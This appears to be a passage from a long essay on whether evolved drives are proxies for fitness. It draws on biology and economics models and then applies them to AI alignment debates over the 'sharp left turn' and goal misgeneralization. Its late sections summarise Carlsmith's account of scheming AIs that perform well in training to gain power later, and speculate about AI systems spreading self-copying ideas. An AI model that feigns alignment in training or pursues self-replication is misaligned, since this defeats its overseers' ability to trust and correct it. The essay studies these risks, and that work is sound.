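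A high rate of error is therefore poor evidence that a proxy fitted ancestral conditions badly. A gull's readiness to roll in pebbles may have served it very well, because ignoring an egg does far more harm than retrieving a pebble. To show that a drive was badly set, we would have to show that a different threshold would have left more descendants. But error management can be used to justify almost any bias after the fact, so it explains a bias only if we can estimate the harm from each kind of error independently of that bias.

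### Generosity to strangers

*Why humans might help strangers* (2015) notes that people regularly help strangers even when nobody seems to be watching and they are unlikely to meet again. Another review, *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?*, gives the example of a traveller who tips a waiter in a country she will never revisit. It also describes the one-shot dictator game, in which one person divides real money between herself and an anonymous stranger and often gives some away.

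According to the "big mistake" hypothesis, this generosity is a clear case of mismatch. Ancestral people lived in small groups and met the same few people all their lives, so being mean to anyone would have hurt them later. Being kind to everyone worked, and there was no selection for recognizing encounters that would not be repeated. Anonymous generosity would then be a misplaced response, like brooding a plaster egg.

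The economist Ernst Fehr and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich rejected this account in *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?* (2003), pointing out that people readily adjust their behaviour to whether they will meet again. In one experiment, members of a group could contribute to a common fund and punish those who did not. They contributed 95 per cent of their money when the group stayed together, but 60 to 70 per cent when it met only once. In another, most people held out for larger offers as soon as later partners could see their record. If people had inherited a rule that ignored such differences, they should have behaved the same way throughout.

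Their other argument is that one-off encounters were common. They use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. Each gets 5 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 7 and the other gets 0. Suppose that the pair will meet again with probability p after each round, and that each stops cooperating for good once the other has defected. Cooperation then pays only if

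p > t/(c − d + t),

where t is the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator (7 − 5 = 2), c is the payoff from mutual cooperation and d the payoff from mutual defection. The threshold here is 2/5, or 0.4. If hunger raises what the lone defector gains from 7 to 12, t becomes 7 and the threshold rises to 0.7.

Fehr and Henrich argue that ancestral people must have faced encounters on both sides of such thresholds. Selection would then have favoured people who defected when a second meeting was unlikely, and anyone who defects when its probability is 0.3 should certainly defect when it is zero. Their evidence comes from recent foragers. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari, an adult with grown children had about 24 exchange partners. People sometimes walked 200 kilometres to visit these partners and stayed among others they hardly knew. Severe droughts struck about twice a century, so a typical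 person lived through one, and in 1952 seven groups converged on a single water hole. Australian foragers had elaborate rituals for bringing strangers into camp, and usually killed strangers who did not perform them.

These examples are convincing evidence that foragers met strangers and that such meetings could be dangerous, but weaker evidence of how often people met only once. Only about 300 Hadza still live mainly by foraging, and each interacts with about a fifth of them in a year. If that fifth were a random draw every year, the chance of meeting a particular person again within ten years would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. A Hadza forager would therefore usually have reason to treat a newcomer to camp well. Earlier populations may have been larger, making repeat meetings less likely.

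Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, accept that some encounters happened only once, but argue that nobody can be certain of this at the time. They simulated 500 agents over 10,000 generations, paired them at random, and gave each a noisy cue to whether it would meet its partner again. The agents worked out the odds as accurately as the cue allowed. Selection could change how often they cooperated when a single meeting seemed more likely.

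In a typical run, half the pairs met only once, and cooperating lowered an agent's payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by 3. An agent that believed it was in a single encounter had a 16 per cent chance of being wrong. Agents evolved to cooperate in 87 per cent of such cases when repeated relationships averaged five rounds, and in 96 per cent when they averaged ten. With a better cue, which was wrong only 7 per cent of the time, agents in the ten-round runs still cooperated in 47 per cent of such cases.

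A simplified calculation shows why. Against a cooperative partner, an agent that cooperates gets 2 in each round, while one that defects gets 3 once and nothing afterwards. Cooperating by mistake in a single encounter therefore loses 1, while defecting by mistake in a ten-round relationship loses 20 − 3 = 17. If the chance of meeting again is 16 per cent, cooperation gains 0.16 × 17 = 2.72 on average and loses 0.84 × 1 = 0.84. At 7 per cent, it gains 1.19 and loses 0.93, a much narrower margin.

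This is an example of error management. The agents' proxy was far from exact, because they wasted their generosity in most of the encounters they judged to be one-time. But the simulated world had not changed, and no agent with the same information could have done much better, so the waste was a lasting part of a good policy.

The model assumes that misplaced trust costs only 1, which limits how much it explains, because a stranger who is a raider can kill. At a 16 per cent chance of meeting again, defection becomes the better choice once misplaced trust costs more than about 3.2. Fehr and Henrich, who describe foragers travelling hundreds of miles to raid and steal wives, think for this reason that trusting strangers in case they met again would have been a mistake.

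The other limit concerns the laboratory. With ten-round relationships, cooperation is advantageous only if the chance of meeting again is above 1/18 (5.6 per cent), and in a well-run anonymous experiment that chance is close to zero. When Fehr and Henrich asked 120 participants in such experiments, 96 per cent said they had believed the instructions. Delton and colleagues can reply that an experimenter's word may have little effect on evolved motives. That is plausible, but it makes the laboratory a new condition after all, since nobody in ancestral conditions could guarantee that two people would never meet again.

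Zefferman, in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-shot Cooperation*, recreated the model with help from Delton and Krasnow and argued that it instead shows the benefits of a psychology for following norms. Delton and Krasnow (2014), in *An independent replication that the evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty explains one-shot cooperation*, argued that his work supports their own. Fehr and Henrich favor an evolutionary explanation in which the generosity itself was adaptive, and others have proposed that groups with cooperative norms outcompeted groups without them. Generosity to strangers is therefore a poor example of a proxy that was exact until recently, because the leading explanations disagree over whether it was ever a mistake.

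### Inferring the past from the drives

Nobody observed the conditions in which these drives evolved. Fehr and Henrich openly reason backwards for part of their case. They argue that because people distinguish strangers from partners, human ancestors must have met strangers often and suffered for mishandling them. Supporters of the big mistake hypothesis can likewise infer a past without anonymity from the apparent waste of anonymous generosity. Both inferences derive the ancestral conditions from the drive, so the drive fits those conditions automatically, and neither inference can serve as evidence that the fit was close.

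Fehr and Henrich avoid part of this circularity by checking their inference against foragers, but they admit that recent foragers are an uncertain guide to ancestral conditions. Farming has taken most of the good land over the past 10,000 years, and the people who still forage mostly live where crops fail. The few known foragers in richer places lived more densely, and some had chiefs and slaves. Even the Hadza get up to 8 per cent of their calories from farmed food. For most of human evolution, people might have eaten more or less honey than recent foragers do, and had more or fewer strangers in their camps.

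The other obstacle is sample size. Suppose the standard deviation of the number of children people have is about equal to the mean. To detect a fitness difference of 0.0001 between two groups of equal size, with the difference at twice its standard error, a researcher would need 800 million people in each. Detecting a loss of 1 per cent would take 80,000 in each. The gap between Hutterite families of more than ten children and modern families of two would show up in a sample of a few dozen. Counting descendants can therefore refute the claim that a proxy was effectively exact, if its misfires reduced fitness enough, but can't confirm it.

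## Why selection might install proxies without any shift

Several economists have argued that an animal aiming at fitness would often have left fewer descendants than its neighbours. For an animal with little information, a short life and a small brain, wanting food can produce more descendants than wanting descendants does. Both diagnoses so far assume instead that an animal aiming at fitness would have done at least as well as its neighbours. On the generalization diagnosis, selection did not favour such an animal, and on the complexity diagnosis, selection could not produce one.

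Economists describe people as maximizing utility, a number that measures how much a person wants an outcome. If evolution shaped utility, it is odd that utility isn't simply a count of offspring. To explain this, economists borrow the principal-agent problem, in which an owner (the principal) hires a manager (the agent) who knows more about the firm's daily operations, and designs a contract to make the manager serve the owner's interests. In the evolutionary version, selection is the principal and the organism is the agent. Selection shapes the organism's wants directly, because wants that lead to more descendants become more common. When these economists write that nature "knows" a fact, they mean that the fact stayed true long enough for suitable wants to spread.

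### Learning from one's own children

Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, considers an animal that must repeatedly choose between options with unknown yields, such as two feeding places. Selection can't build in the right choice, because the places differ from one generation to the next, but the effect of food on reproduction is much more stable. If the animal's utility from food matches that effect, it can do as well as possible in the long run with a simple rule of thumb that uses no beliefs about probabilities.

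Real animals can handle the learning part of this task. *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (Robson, 2001), a survey, describes an experiment in which great tits chose between two food sources with unknown chances of success. The birds gave up some food early to find out which source was better, and came within 5 per cent of the theoretical maximum.

The animal could instead judge each source by how many offspring it had after using it, but one animal has very few offspring to judge by. Robson and Robalino (2025) give an example with two options in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*. Option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and option B reverses these probabilities. An individual tries each once, commits to whichever produced more, and tosses a coin if they tie. It commits to B, the worse option, one time in three.

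An individual born with a taste for A has 5/3 offspring on average, and one born with a taste for B has 4/3. An individual that experiments averages 14/9 after it settles on one, about 7 per cent fewer than the one born preferring A. In a population like the human one, that loss is hundreds of times larger than the threshold below which chance outweighs selection. More trials help only slowly. An individual that tried each option three times would have had nine offspring on average by then, and would still choose wrongly about one time in five.

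Robson compares utility to the scores in the chess program Deep Blue. A program that can look only a few moves ahead can't determine which move wins, so it needs a score for each piece and position, which programmers could work out from many complete games. Symons mocked the idea of a chess program that contained only the rule "win". In Robson's terms, such a program lacks these scores, and a taste for food might do the same job as a score for holding a rook.

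### Tastes that correct mistakes

Even an animal that can estimate the consequences of its acts might do better with a taste for the acts themselves. *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) models an agent with a single decision, such as whether to eat a steak. The agent survives to reproduce with probability p if it eats and q if it refuses. It does not know p or q but receives a signal about each. Crucially, it must use the same rule to turn every signal into an estimate, even if one kind of signal is much less reliable than the other.

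The agent gets a utility of 1 from success, and selection can add a utility of y for the act of eating. The agent therefore eats whenever

y + (estimated p − estimated q) > 0.

Selection should favour the y that makes the agent undecided exactly when eating makes no difference to reproduction on average. So y = 0, which means caring about reproduction alone, is best only if the agent's estimates are right on average when it thinks eating and not eating are equally good. An agent that fully understood the causes and statistics of its world would meet this condition, and Samuelson and Swinkels show that such an agent does strictly better if it cares only about descendants. An agent whose estimates are wrong on average in these cases does better with some liking or dislike for eating.

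In one of their examples, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and the agent sees it perfectly. The true q is always 1/3, but the agent's signal about it is pure noise between 0 and 1. An agent that cared only about success would eat whenever p exceeded the noise, and would succeed half the time. The best y is 1/3, which raises its chance of success to about 52.5 per cent. If it knew q, it would succeed 55.6 per cent of the time. The taste therefore recovers a little under half of what the agent loses through ignorance of q, with no change in the agent or its world.

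The utility that selection attaches to an act need not match the act's average importance. If the agent already understands how valuable something is, an extra taste for it adds nothing. The taste should be strongest where the agent's information is poor. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest blinking as an example, since people can't go more than a few seconds without blinking, and it is hard to imagine anyone having good evidence that they should go longer.

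They apply similar reasoning to fear. Suppose that each crossing of a swamp full of poisonous snakes carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite, and that the swamp otherwise shows no sign of danger. A poisonous mushroom kills twice in 1,000 meals and makes the eater ill the rest of the time. Eating the mushroom is twice as likely to kill as crossing the swamp, but someone who wrongly trusts the mushroom falls ill and stops eating it. Someone who wrongly trusts the swamp and crosses it twice a day has about an even chance of dying within a year. A fear of snakes that ignores reassurance could therefore be useful even to people who reason fairly well about other dangers.

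The same model accounts for some of the temptation that popular writers blame on modern life. A hunter may have good information about whether a particular trip is too dangerous, but poorer information about whether to refuse a steak already in hand, because a famine may come after many good years. Selection should therefore favour a stronger urge to eat the steak than to hunt for one. It could do this by making an uneaten steak unpleasant to look at, so that people would rather keep cashews in the pantry than on the table. Samuelson and Swinkels accept that abundant food helps explain why people struggle not to overeat, but they argue that the inner conflict itself could have evolved without any mismatch.

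Samuelson and Swinkels's conclusion depends on tastes being much easier to inherit than knowledge. A mutation can make an animal like carrots slightly more, and selection can keep that change without the animal knowing anything about vitamin A. They estimate that a basic grammar fills a couple of dozen pages, whereas even current knowledge of nutrition would fill thousands. They admit that a single rule for every signal is unrealistic, but the result requires only that an animal's rules be cruder than the range of situations it meets, which seems hard to deny.

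### Combining inherited and local information

*Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, a preliminary draft by Luis Rayo and Arthur Robson (2012), models an animal that reasons perfectly but has only part of the relevant information. Some facts, such as the value of fatty food, have been stable over evolutionary time. Others, such as where the prey is today, are available only to the living animal.

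If an animal knew both the stable facts and its local circumstances, it could simply maximize expected offspring. If selection could equip it with a separate response to every local circumstance, it would not need to reason. Rayo and Robson consider both arrangements unrealistic. They instead suppose that selection builds the stable facts into utility, which the animal then maximizes using its local information. They prove that, under some conditions on how actions and information affect fitness, the best possible behaviour results from a utility equal to offspring plus a term for the action. Utility from offspring alone almost always does worse.

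Suppose fitness falls with the square of the distance between an action, such as how much food to store, and an ideal amount that nobody knows exactly. The inherited estimate of the ideal is 10 and the animal's own estimate is 6. Let λ be the precision of the inherited estimate as a share of the total, say 3/4. The best action is then 3/4 × 10 + 1/4 × 6 = 9. An animal that cared only about offspring would choose 6, because it does not know about the 10. The utility that leads it to choose 9 is

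offspring − (λ / (1 − λ)) × (amount stored − 10)²,

in which λ / (1 − λ) is 3. If the inherited estimate were worthless, the second term would disappear and the animal would care only about offspring. If the animal's own estimate were worthless, offspring would drop out and it would care only about storing 10.

This animal would store more food even if it expected to have fewer offspring as a result. Someone who could read its motives would conclude that fitness was not its goal, yet no animal with the same information could leave more descendants. The model does not show how selection arrived at such motives. Rayo and Robson say the choice among equally effective arrangements may be a historical accident.

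### Simulated foragers

Singh, Lewis and colleagues tested the idea with simulated learners in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. Each program learned from an internal reward, while the researchers measured its fitness separately, by how many times it ate in its lifetime. They then searched for the reward that led to the highest average fitness. Like selection acting on drives, the search favored rewards that raised fitness, though it did not imitate mutation and inheritance. The candidates always included a reward given only for eating.

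In one task, a learner moved around a grid of 36 squares with two boxes in random corners. A closed box always held food, which escaped unless the learner ate it immediately after opening the box. An open box closed after ten steps on average. Of the 54,000 reward functions that Singh and colleagues tried, the best one rewarded opening boxes as well as eating. Learners with this reward function ran back and forth between the boxes, while those rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside one box for it to close.

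The difference was clearest when lifetimes lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes held no food for the first 10,000. Learners rewarded for opening boxes practised throughout the first half and were ready when food appeared. An even larger reward for opening boxes was harmful, because some learners opened more boxes but did not stop to eat.

The other task used a grid of nine squares with three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and after the learner ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two. The learner could see the worm only when both were on the same square. It also planned as if what it could currently see were the complete state of the environment, so it kept predicting worms where it had found them before. Singh and colleagues combined a reward for eating with a reward for doing something the learner had not done recently. The table gives the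 results for lifetimes of 10,000 steps, averaged over 200 simulated environments.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating alone | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The reward function that yielded the most worms gave novelty nearly seven times as much weight as worms. That weighting was best only because the learner's beliefs were poor. A learner that remembered which corridors it had checked since its last meal could be rewarded only for eating, check the corridors in turn, and get more than 1,000 worms. Singh and colleagues likewise say that a reward for fitness alone would eventually produce the best behaviour if the learner lived long enough in a stable world and could represent that world adequately. Even then, it might eat little while learning.

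These simulations are tiny, and the researchers chose which features a reward could include. They are still useful here because a goal other than fitness scored highest by a wide margin, even though the search and the scoring used the same range of environments.

### The grandchild counter

The idea that selection might install proxies without any shift in conditions can seem wrong about people. Ancestral humans could count, and they knew what a grandchild was. Yet most people today feel little more pleasure at the thought of a hundred grandchildren than of two, and they put far more effort into comfort and status than into having grandchildren. An ancestor who wanted only as many surviving grandchildren as possible, and pursued everything else as a means to that, would surely have had more of them.

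This thought experiment rules out one simple explanation, that selection could not make people want descendants because people had no concept of genetic fitness. Grandchildren are a good proxy for fitness, and people can count them without knowing any genetics. But they are still a proxy, because a woman who counted only grandchildren would ignore her nieces and nephews, and a full sister's child carries the same share of her genes as a grandchild does, a quarter on average.

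A count of grandchildren would also be nearly useless as feedback. A person's first grandchild is usually born when that person is 40 to 60, and in a population of constant size people have four on average. If some way of feeding infants raised that average by 5 per cent, someone would have to compare about 3,200 people who used it with 3,200 who did not to detect the increase, by the same calculation as for differences in fitness.

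So the counter would have to rely on her beliefs about what leads to grandchildren, and Samuelson and Swinkels's condition applies to her. Without hunger, she would eat only as much as she believed she needed. Without pain or disgust, she would need a theory of infection to avoid it. When a wrong belief affected a close decision, a woman with ordinary drives would tend to do better.

Selection might instead have kept hunger, fear and lust and added a very strong desire for grandchildren. The models allow this. In Rayo and Robson's model, the best utility function includes offspring unless the individual's own information is worthless, so the model does not explain why many people's desire for descendants is as weak as it is. One plausible reason is that the sex drive and love of babies already led to children, so the desire would have helped only where people had a real choice. They had some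 choice, since withdrawal is an old method of contraception, so a stronger desire might have spread if the right mutations had arisen. Nobody has measured how much it would have added to people's number of descendants.

The intuition is much safer for the present. A person today can learn how conception works, can usually keep infants alive, and can have far more children than the average couple in a rich country. Planning for descendants would succeed under these conditions, but that tells us little about how well it would have worked among people who knew much less.

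### When the difference became costly

A shift in conditions therefore explains less than is usually claimed. The two kinds of kimu did equally well until something gave one an advantage. In the economists' models, an animal with drives already did better in ancestral conditions than an animal aiming at offspring. More cases of the same kind would have favoured the drives more reliably. The animal's goal differed from fitness before conditions changed, and the shift made that difference harmful.

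The worm-eating learner shows how abruptly this can happen. Suppose someone put it beside a worm that never ran out. With the weights in the table, it would get a reward of about 0.15 a step for eating at every step and about 0.9 for touring the grid, so it would spend most of its life walking away from food. The learner rewarded only for eating, which nearly starved in the corridors, could stay and eat at every step. Rayo and Robson similarly say that their mechanism may no longer be optimal for people now that contraception exists.

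A change in what the animal knows can have the same effect as a change in its surroundings. In the storage example, suppose better evidence reduced λ from 3/4 to 1/4 while the two estimates stayed at 10 and 6. The best amount to store would fall from 9 to 7. An animal with the old utility would keep storing 9, even though the climate, the food and the winter had not changed.

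## A generalization problem or a complexity problem?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, who leads it, use the history of human drives as a warning about training artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky's best-known version is in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. In item 16, he argues that a system trained hard on exactly the right loss function, the score that training tries to minimize, does not thereby adopt that function as a goal that it will keep pursuing in new conditions. As evidence, he says that selection had "a very exact, very simple loss function", inclusive fitness, and humans still do not explicitly pursue it. In item 15, he writes that people stopped serving fitness when contraception and other advanced technology arrived faster than selection could respond,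 long after farming began.

Soares expects something similar in AI, a "sharp left turn" in which a system's abilities suddenly begin to work in many new areas but the good behaviour its developers trained into it does not carry over. Apes, he says, ate because they were hungry and could not have reasoned about fitness. When their descendants became able to reason about it, they did not start eating for the sake of their genes, and they went on to invent condoms.

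The two men's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presents the analogy to general readers. Its thesis, as *IABIED Book Review* quotes it, is that any superintelligence built with methods remotely like today's would lead to everyone on Earth dying. Its evolutionary example is taste. Selection for energy-rich food left people with oddly specific preferences, such as liking ice cream frozen but not melted. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that a trained system's preferences may be just as hard to predict from its training.

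As an explanation of why selection missed, the argument needs these steps:

1. Inclusive fitness is short to state.
2. Selection pushed hard towards it for a very long time.
3. Organisms, including humans, did not acquire it as a goal.
4. Ancestral conditions contained almost no cases in which pursuing fitness and pursuing its proxies called for different acts.
5. Selection therefore missed fitness because of what its cases left out, and not because the target takes too much information to specify.

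Yudkowsky and Soares state the first three steps explicitly. They date the failure late, which suggests the fourth, and the fourth is also close to Shah's account of training. The conclusion does not strictly follow, because animals that knew too little to benefit from aiming at fitness would have evolved proxies anyway. Yudkowsky grants in *Thou Art Godshatter* that it is hard to build a creature that reasons well enough about consequences. The fourth step also holds better for some drives, such as a taste for honey, than for others, such as generosity to strangers.

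### How short the target is

Soares, posting as So8res, asks parents in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022) whether they fundamentally care that their children have genomes. The post's sharpest question is whether the reader would agree to die immediately and be replaced by something made of the same atoms and working as hard as possible to spread the reader's genes. Someone whose only goal was fitness should accept without hesitation.

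The AI researcher Alex Turner objected that fitness is under-defined here. The usual definition doesn't settle whether a copy of a gene must be a molecule or could be the same information stored in binary. Until now every copy has been a molecule, so the two definitions have always agreed. In *A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a future treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other machinery and makes the child immune to disease. They expect that most parents would eventually want it. Those parents would fail to pass on their genes under the molecular definition, but they might succeed under the other one if somebody kept the sequence on file and went on copying it.

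Turner's objection weakens the first premise only slightly, because each version of fitness is still short and hardly anybody pursues any of them. But it shows that a short target can be ambiguous in the same way as a proxy. A developer may find that a one-line goal had two readings, which agreed until a new situation arose.

### Fitness as a measure of selection

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and psychology, rejects the second premise. In his view, fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not a target that selection pushes towards. Selection favours long fur in a cold place and short fur in a warm one. It favours bacteria that make a poison and its antidote, and later, in other circumstances, bacteria that make neither. He contrasts this with AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. Its training rewarded winning throughout, so everything it learned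 served that goal. The bacteria are more like a program rewarded for winning, then for losing, then for winning again. Sotala concludes that because developers can reward one goal throughout, their systems may acquire it more reliably than animals acquired the goal of fitness.

One reader replied with the example of moths. Whether dark or pale moths spread depends on which survive better. Survival and reproduction explain a shift in either direction, so they describe what selection favours better than any rule about colour does. This would not hold if a breeder chose a colour first and arranged for moths of that colour to survive. Another reader pointed out that an animal can inherit the rule "long fur if cold, short fur if warm", and that selection favoured that rule all along. A rule that gave the best response to every possible circumstance would be enormous, and it would amount to fitness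 itself. Animals carry only parts of it, because each response needs machinery, and machinery that a lineage does not use decays.

Sotala is right that selection has no aim, but the premise survives in a weaker form, in which selection always sorted animals by how many descendants their kind left. It sorted behaviour, not motives, and a wish for descendants added little to what lust and love of babies already achieved. Selection may therefore have pushed only weakly towards fitness as an explicit goal, even though it pushed strongly towards behaviour that served fitness. That makes the third premise less surprising than "very exact, very simple loss function" suggests.

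### The success of the species

Jacob Cannell denies that the proxies failed. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* he measures success by the number of copies of a species' genes and puts humans more than 10,000 times above a typical species of great ape. He argues that if intelligence tended to break the link between drives and reproduction, we should find traces of species that became intelligent and then stopped breeding, such as intelligent dinosaurs that suddenly died out or ruined cities built by early relatives of the elephant. He thinks Soares criticises a detail of the design and ignores the result.

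A critic replied that selection favours genes that increase their share of the population, not its size, so a gene can spread even when this harms everybody. Suppose that carriers of a gene have 1 per cent more children than non-carriers, but that everyone's number of children falls in proportion to how common the gene is, by half once all carry it. The fall affects both groups equally, so carriers keep their advantage. The gene rises from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent in about 920 generations, and by then people are having about half as many children as before. A gene with the opposite effects would disappear even though it helped the species. Cannell answered that groups and species compete too, which limits the spread of harmful genes. The critic accepted this but held that most of the selection that shaped humans happened within the species.

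The absence of ruins is weaker evidence than Cannell thinks. As far as anyone knows, only one species has ever developed advanced technology, so we should expect a world without ruins whether or not technology usually ends badly for the species that develop it. And farming and medicine caused so much of the growth in human numbers that this growth is weak evidence about human motives.

The two continued the dispute in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*. Cannell argued that the species is the right unit, since many individuals of any species leave no young, and a population can do well by fitness when nearly every member pursues something else. He also cited men who go to great lengths to donate sperm, sometimes committing crimes. His opponent replied that such men are rare, and that Elon Musk, who has many children, could have had far more by donating sperm. The opponent also dropped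 the claim that humans are out of line with evolution's "utility function", because selection does not plan ahead and has no such function. The third premise requires only the claim that remains, which is that a process that selected very hard for one thing produced creatures that want another.

The blogger dynomight, in *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, separates two questions that Cannell and his critics tend to treat as one: how well selection divided fitness into sub-goals, such as safety, status and parenting, and how firmly people still hold those sub-goals. The post scores seven sub-goals out of ten for how strongly modern people pursue them compared with their ancestors, though dynomight says the scores are guesses. Status got 10, bodily needs 9.5, parenting 7 and friendship 6, and the average was 8.2. The division into sub-goals did much worse, because none of them leads people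 to donate sperm or eggs, which is the best reproductive strategy now available and may have given one Dutch donor 1,000 children.

If dynomight is roughly right, selection had more success with a long list of wants, each with its own exceptions, than with one short goal, which is the reverse of what the complexity diagnosis predicts. But the evidence is less independent than it looks, because psychologists drew up lists of human sub-goals by looking at what humans want. dynomight calls this painting the target around the arrow, and tries to avoid it by counting only wants that plainly helped ancestral people reproduce. That helps, but the list would still be missing any wants that selection favored but failed to produce.

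### Ice cream and learning within a lifetime

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, concludes that modern life is not a test of ancestral training, because people who like ice cream today have usually eaten it since childhood. Selection built the circuits that generate reward, and those circuits train each brain from birth. A child who eats ice cream gets a reward and becomes more likely to eat it again, which is how reward is supposed to work. The ancestral hunter and the modern shopper started with the same learning system and trained it on different data. In machine learning, by contrast, distribution shift means that a system meets new kinds of inputs after its training has finished.

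Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, estimates that a brain updating itself twice a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion updates, while selection adjusts the genome once. Pope argues that to repeat selection's failure, a developer would have to build a learner whose own goals left out human values, give it billions of times more computation than the process meant to guide it, and let it run unsupervised. The paper compares selection to a car company run by "insane space clowns" who use landmines as hubcaps, and argues that sensible manufacturers can learn nothing from its cars exploding.

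One commenter replied that both processes count as training. Developers train a language model on vast amounts of text and then give it something new to read, and this reading is like a lifetime after a long evolutionary history.

Pope's point works well for learned tastes but less well for birds and insects. A female mayfly that lays her eggs on a shiny plastic sheet is applying an inherited response, not one learned from rewards, to an input her ancestors rarely met. This is an ordinary distribution shift. People's inherited reward circuits do the same when they respond to ice cream, so the human case still involves a distribution shift, in the circuits that train people's tastes. Something similar would happen in AI if developers trained a system on a reward that stopped tracking what they wanted once the system found unusual situations. Pope answers that developers choose the rewards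 and the data and can look at what they are rewarding. That is a real advantage, but it covers only the situations that come up in training.

Yudkowsky calls evolution "the only case we know about", a claim that Turner (writing as TurnTrout) quotes and disputes. Pope recommends studying learning within human lifetimes, which supplies billions of cases. Those cases would show how rewards shape what people want, but they have no bearing on whether natural selection produced the right rewards.

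Yudkowsky has suggested that a forecaster who knew only ancestral tastes would expect people to love bear fat with honey and salt, and would not think of ice cream. *I ate bear fat with honey and salt flakes* reports that about ten people tried the mixture. None of the six who filled in a survey rated it below 7, and two liked it more than ice cream. The forecaster would have been roughly right about what people like and wrong only about their favourite. This is weak evidence, from six volunteers at a gathering of writers, but it counts against the idea that evolved tastes generalize at random.

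### How complexity gets back in

When two rules agree in every case the learner meets, its inductive bias decides between them, and that bias may favour the simpler one. Suppose each extra yes-or-no choice needed to specify a rule makes it half as common in the starting mixture. If the proxy needs 20 choices and the target needs 30, the proxy starts out 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as common. Cases on which the two do equally well don't change that ratio, however many there are.

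If each separating case halves the proxy's numbers relative to the target's, ten cases bring the two level and 17 bring the target to 99 per cent. A target that needed 130 choices would take 110 cases to draw level. If each case reduced the proxy's relative numbers by only 1 per cent, even the 30-choice target would need about 690 cases to draw level. In this model, the complexity of the target sets how many separating cases a learner needs, but it never makes the target impossible to reach, and simplicity does not guarantee reaching it.

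A rule's complexity depends on its length in the machinery the learner already has, and by that measure fitness is a complex rule for a goose. The second of Sotala's critics drew the same conclusion, that selection settles on whatever is easiest to build among the things that match fitness locally. The first premise is therefore true in a sense, but it supports the argument less than it appears to. Fitness has a short definition in English, which shows that it is simple for us, but the fifth step depends on it having been simple for the animals.

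The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) notes that for most of their history humans had no concept of inclusive fitness that a drive could attach to, whereas an advanced AI system would already have concepts for the goal its developers intended and for many rival goals. A complex target such as honesty might then be easy to instill, because training would only need to connect the system's motives to something it already understood. Human approval, one of the likelier proxies, would be easy to instill for the same reason.

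Carlsmith also describes research by Chris Mingard and colleagues that bears on how closely training resembles the model above. In some settings, the usual training method gives roughly the same result as drawing untrained networks at random until one performs as well as the trained one. Among networks that perform equally well, training would then tend to produce the most common kind. Carlsmith suspects that the path training takes also matters, as the path plausibly does in evolution, which has to build in small steps and seems to have had great trouble producing wheels.

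### Freezing technology

Carlsmith asks what would happen if technology stopped at its present level and selection went on acting on humans for a vastly longer time. He considers three kinds of people who might come to dominate. The first would value inclusive fitness itself. The second would value something very close to it, such as having as many children as possible, without thinking about fitness at all. The third would have quite different long-term goals and would pursue fitness as a way to gain power for them. This third kind stands for what he calls schemers, AI systems that perform well in training so as to get power later.

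Carlsmith doesn't claim to know the answer. Existing human values are already close to fitness, since most people care about children and family, so a modest change could produce the second kind. But many long-term goals would give someone a reason to seek descendants and influence, so the third kind has many possible starting points. He finds it plausible that groups with long horizons and strong ideologies would eventually win. He also considers the comparison with AI loose in several ways, because selection acts on genomes that build brains that then learn values, populations change through culture as well as genes, and people have no equivalent of an AI's chance to escape its developers.

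If the problem is one of generalization, the gap between what people want and what increases their fitness should shrink, because contraceptives and sperm banks now create cases where the two differ that ancestral people rarely met. It might shrink fast by evolutionary standards. If an inherited wish for a larger family gave its bearers 10 per cent more children, it would spread from 1 per cent of people to half in about 48 generations, or 1,200 to 1,450 years. Technology would have to stay the same for that long, which is why Carlsmith has to assume that it does. Selection would also need inherited variation, which can be lacking, as the butterfly that still lays its eggs on garlic mustard shows.

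But even then, selection would probably not install fitness as a goal. Once technology stands still, "have as many children as you can by any available means" and "maximise inclusive fitness" again lead to nearly the same behaviour, so selection would barely favour one over the other. It would fit a new proxy to the new conditions. It would also barely distinguish people with either of these goals from people who wanted descendants only as a step to power, until the latter used that power.

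Culture could distort the experiment. dynomight thinks that much of people's remaining interest in having children comes from parents who pass it on, and worries that AI systems that talk to one another might develop their own culture. The ideas that spread best in that culture could be the ones that lead systems to copy themselves, whatever goals their developers chose.

### What each diagnosis predicts

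The two diagnoses can agree that selection missed fitness and still disagree about what else we should find.

| Question | Generalization problem | Complexity problem |
|---|---|---|
| Did costly misfires come before the shift? | Rarely. They begin when a feature the drive responds to leaves its old range | Yes. They were common in ancestral conditions, and a shift can only make them worse |
| Does more varied training cure the miss? | Yes, if the new cases separate the target from its proxies. More of the old cases do nothing | Only slowly. Each new case corrects a little, and errors remain in familiar conditions |
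| Are longer targets missed more often? | Not if training separates each part of the target from its rivals equally well | Yes, even with equally good cases |

The answer to the first question depends on the drive. Errors that reduced fitness in ancestral conditions are also poor evidence that the problem is complexity, because an animal that can't get the necessary information will make them however simple its target is. Reed warblers, for example, feed cuckoos because their cues are ambiguous, even though "feed your own young" is a simple target.

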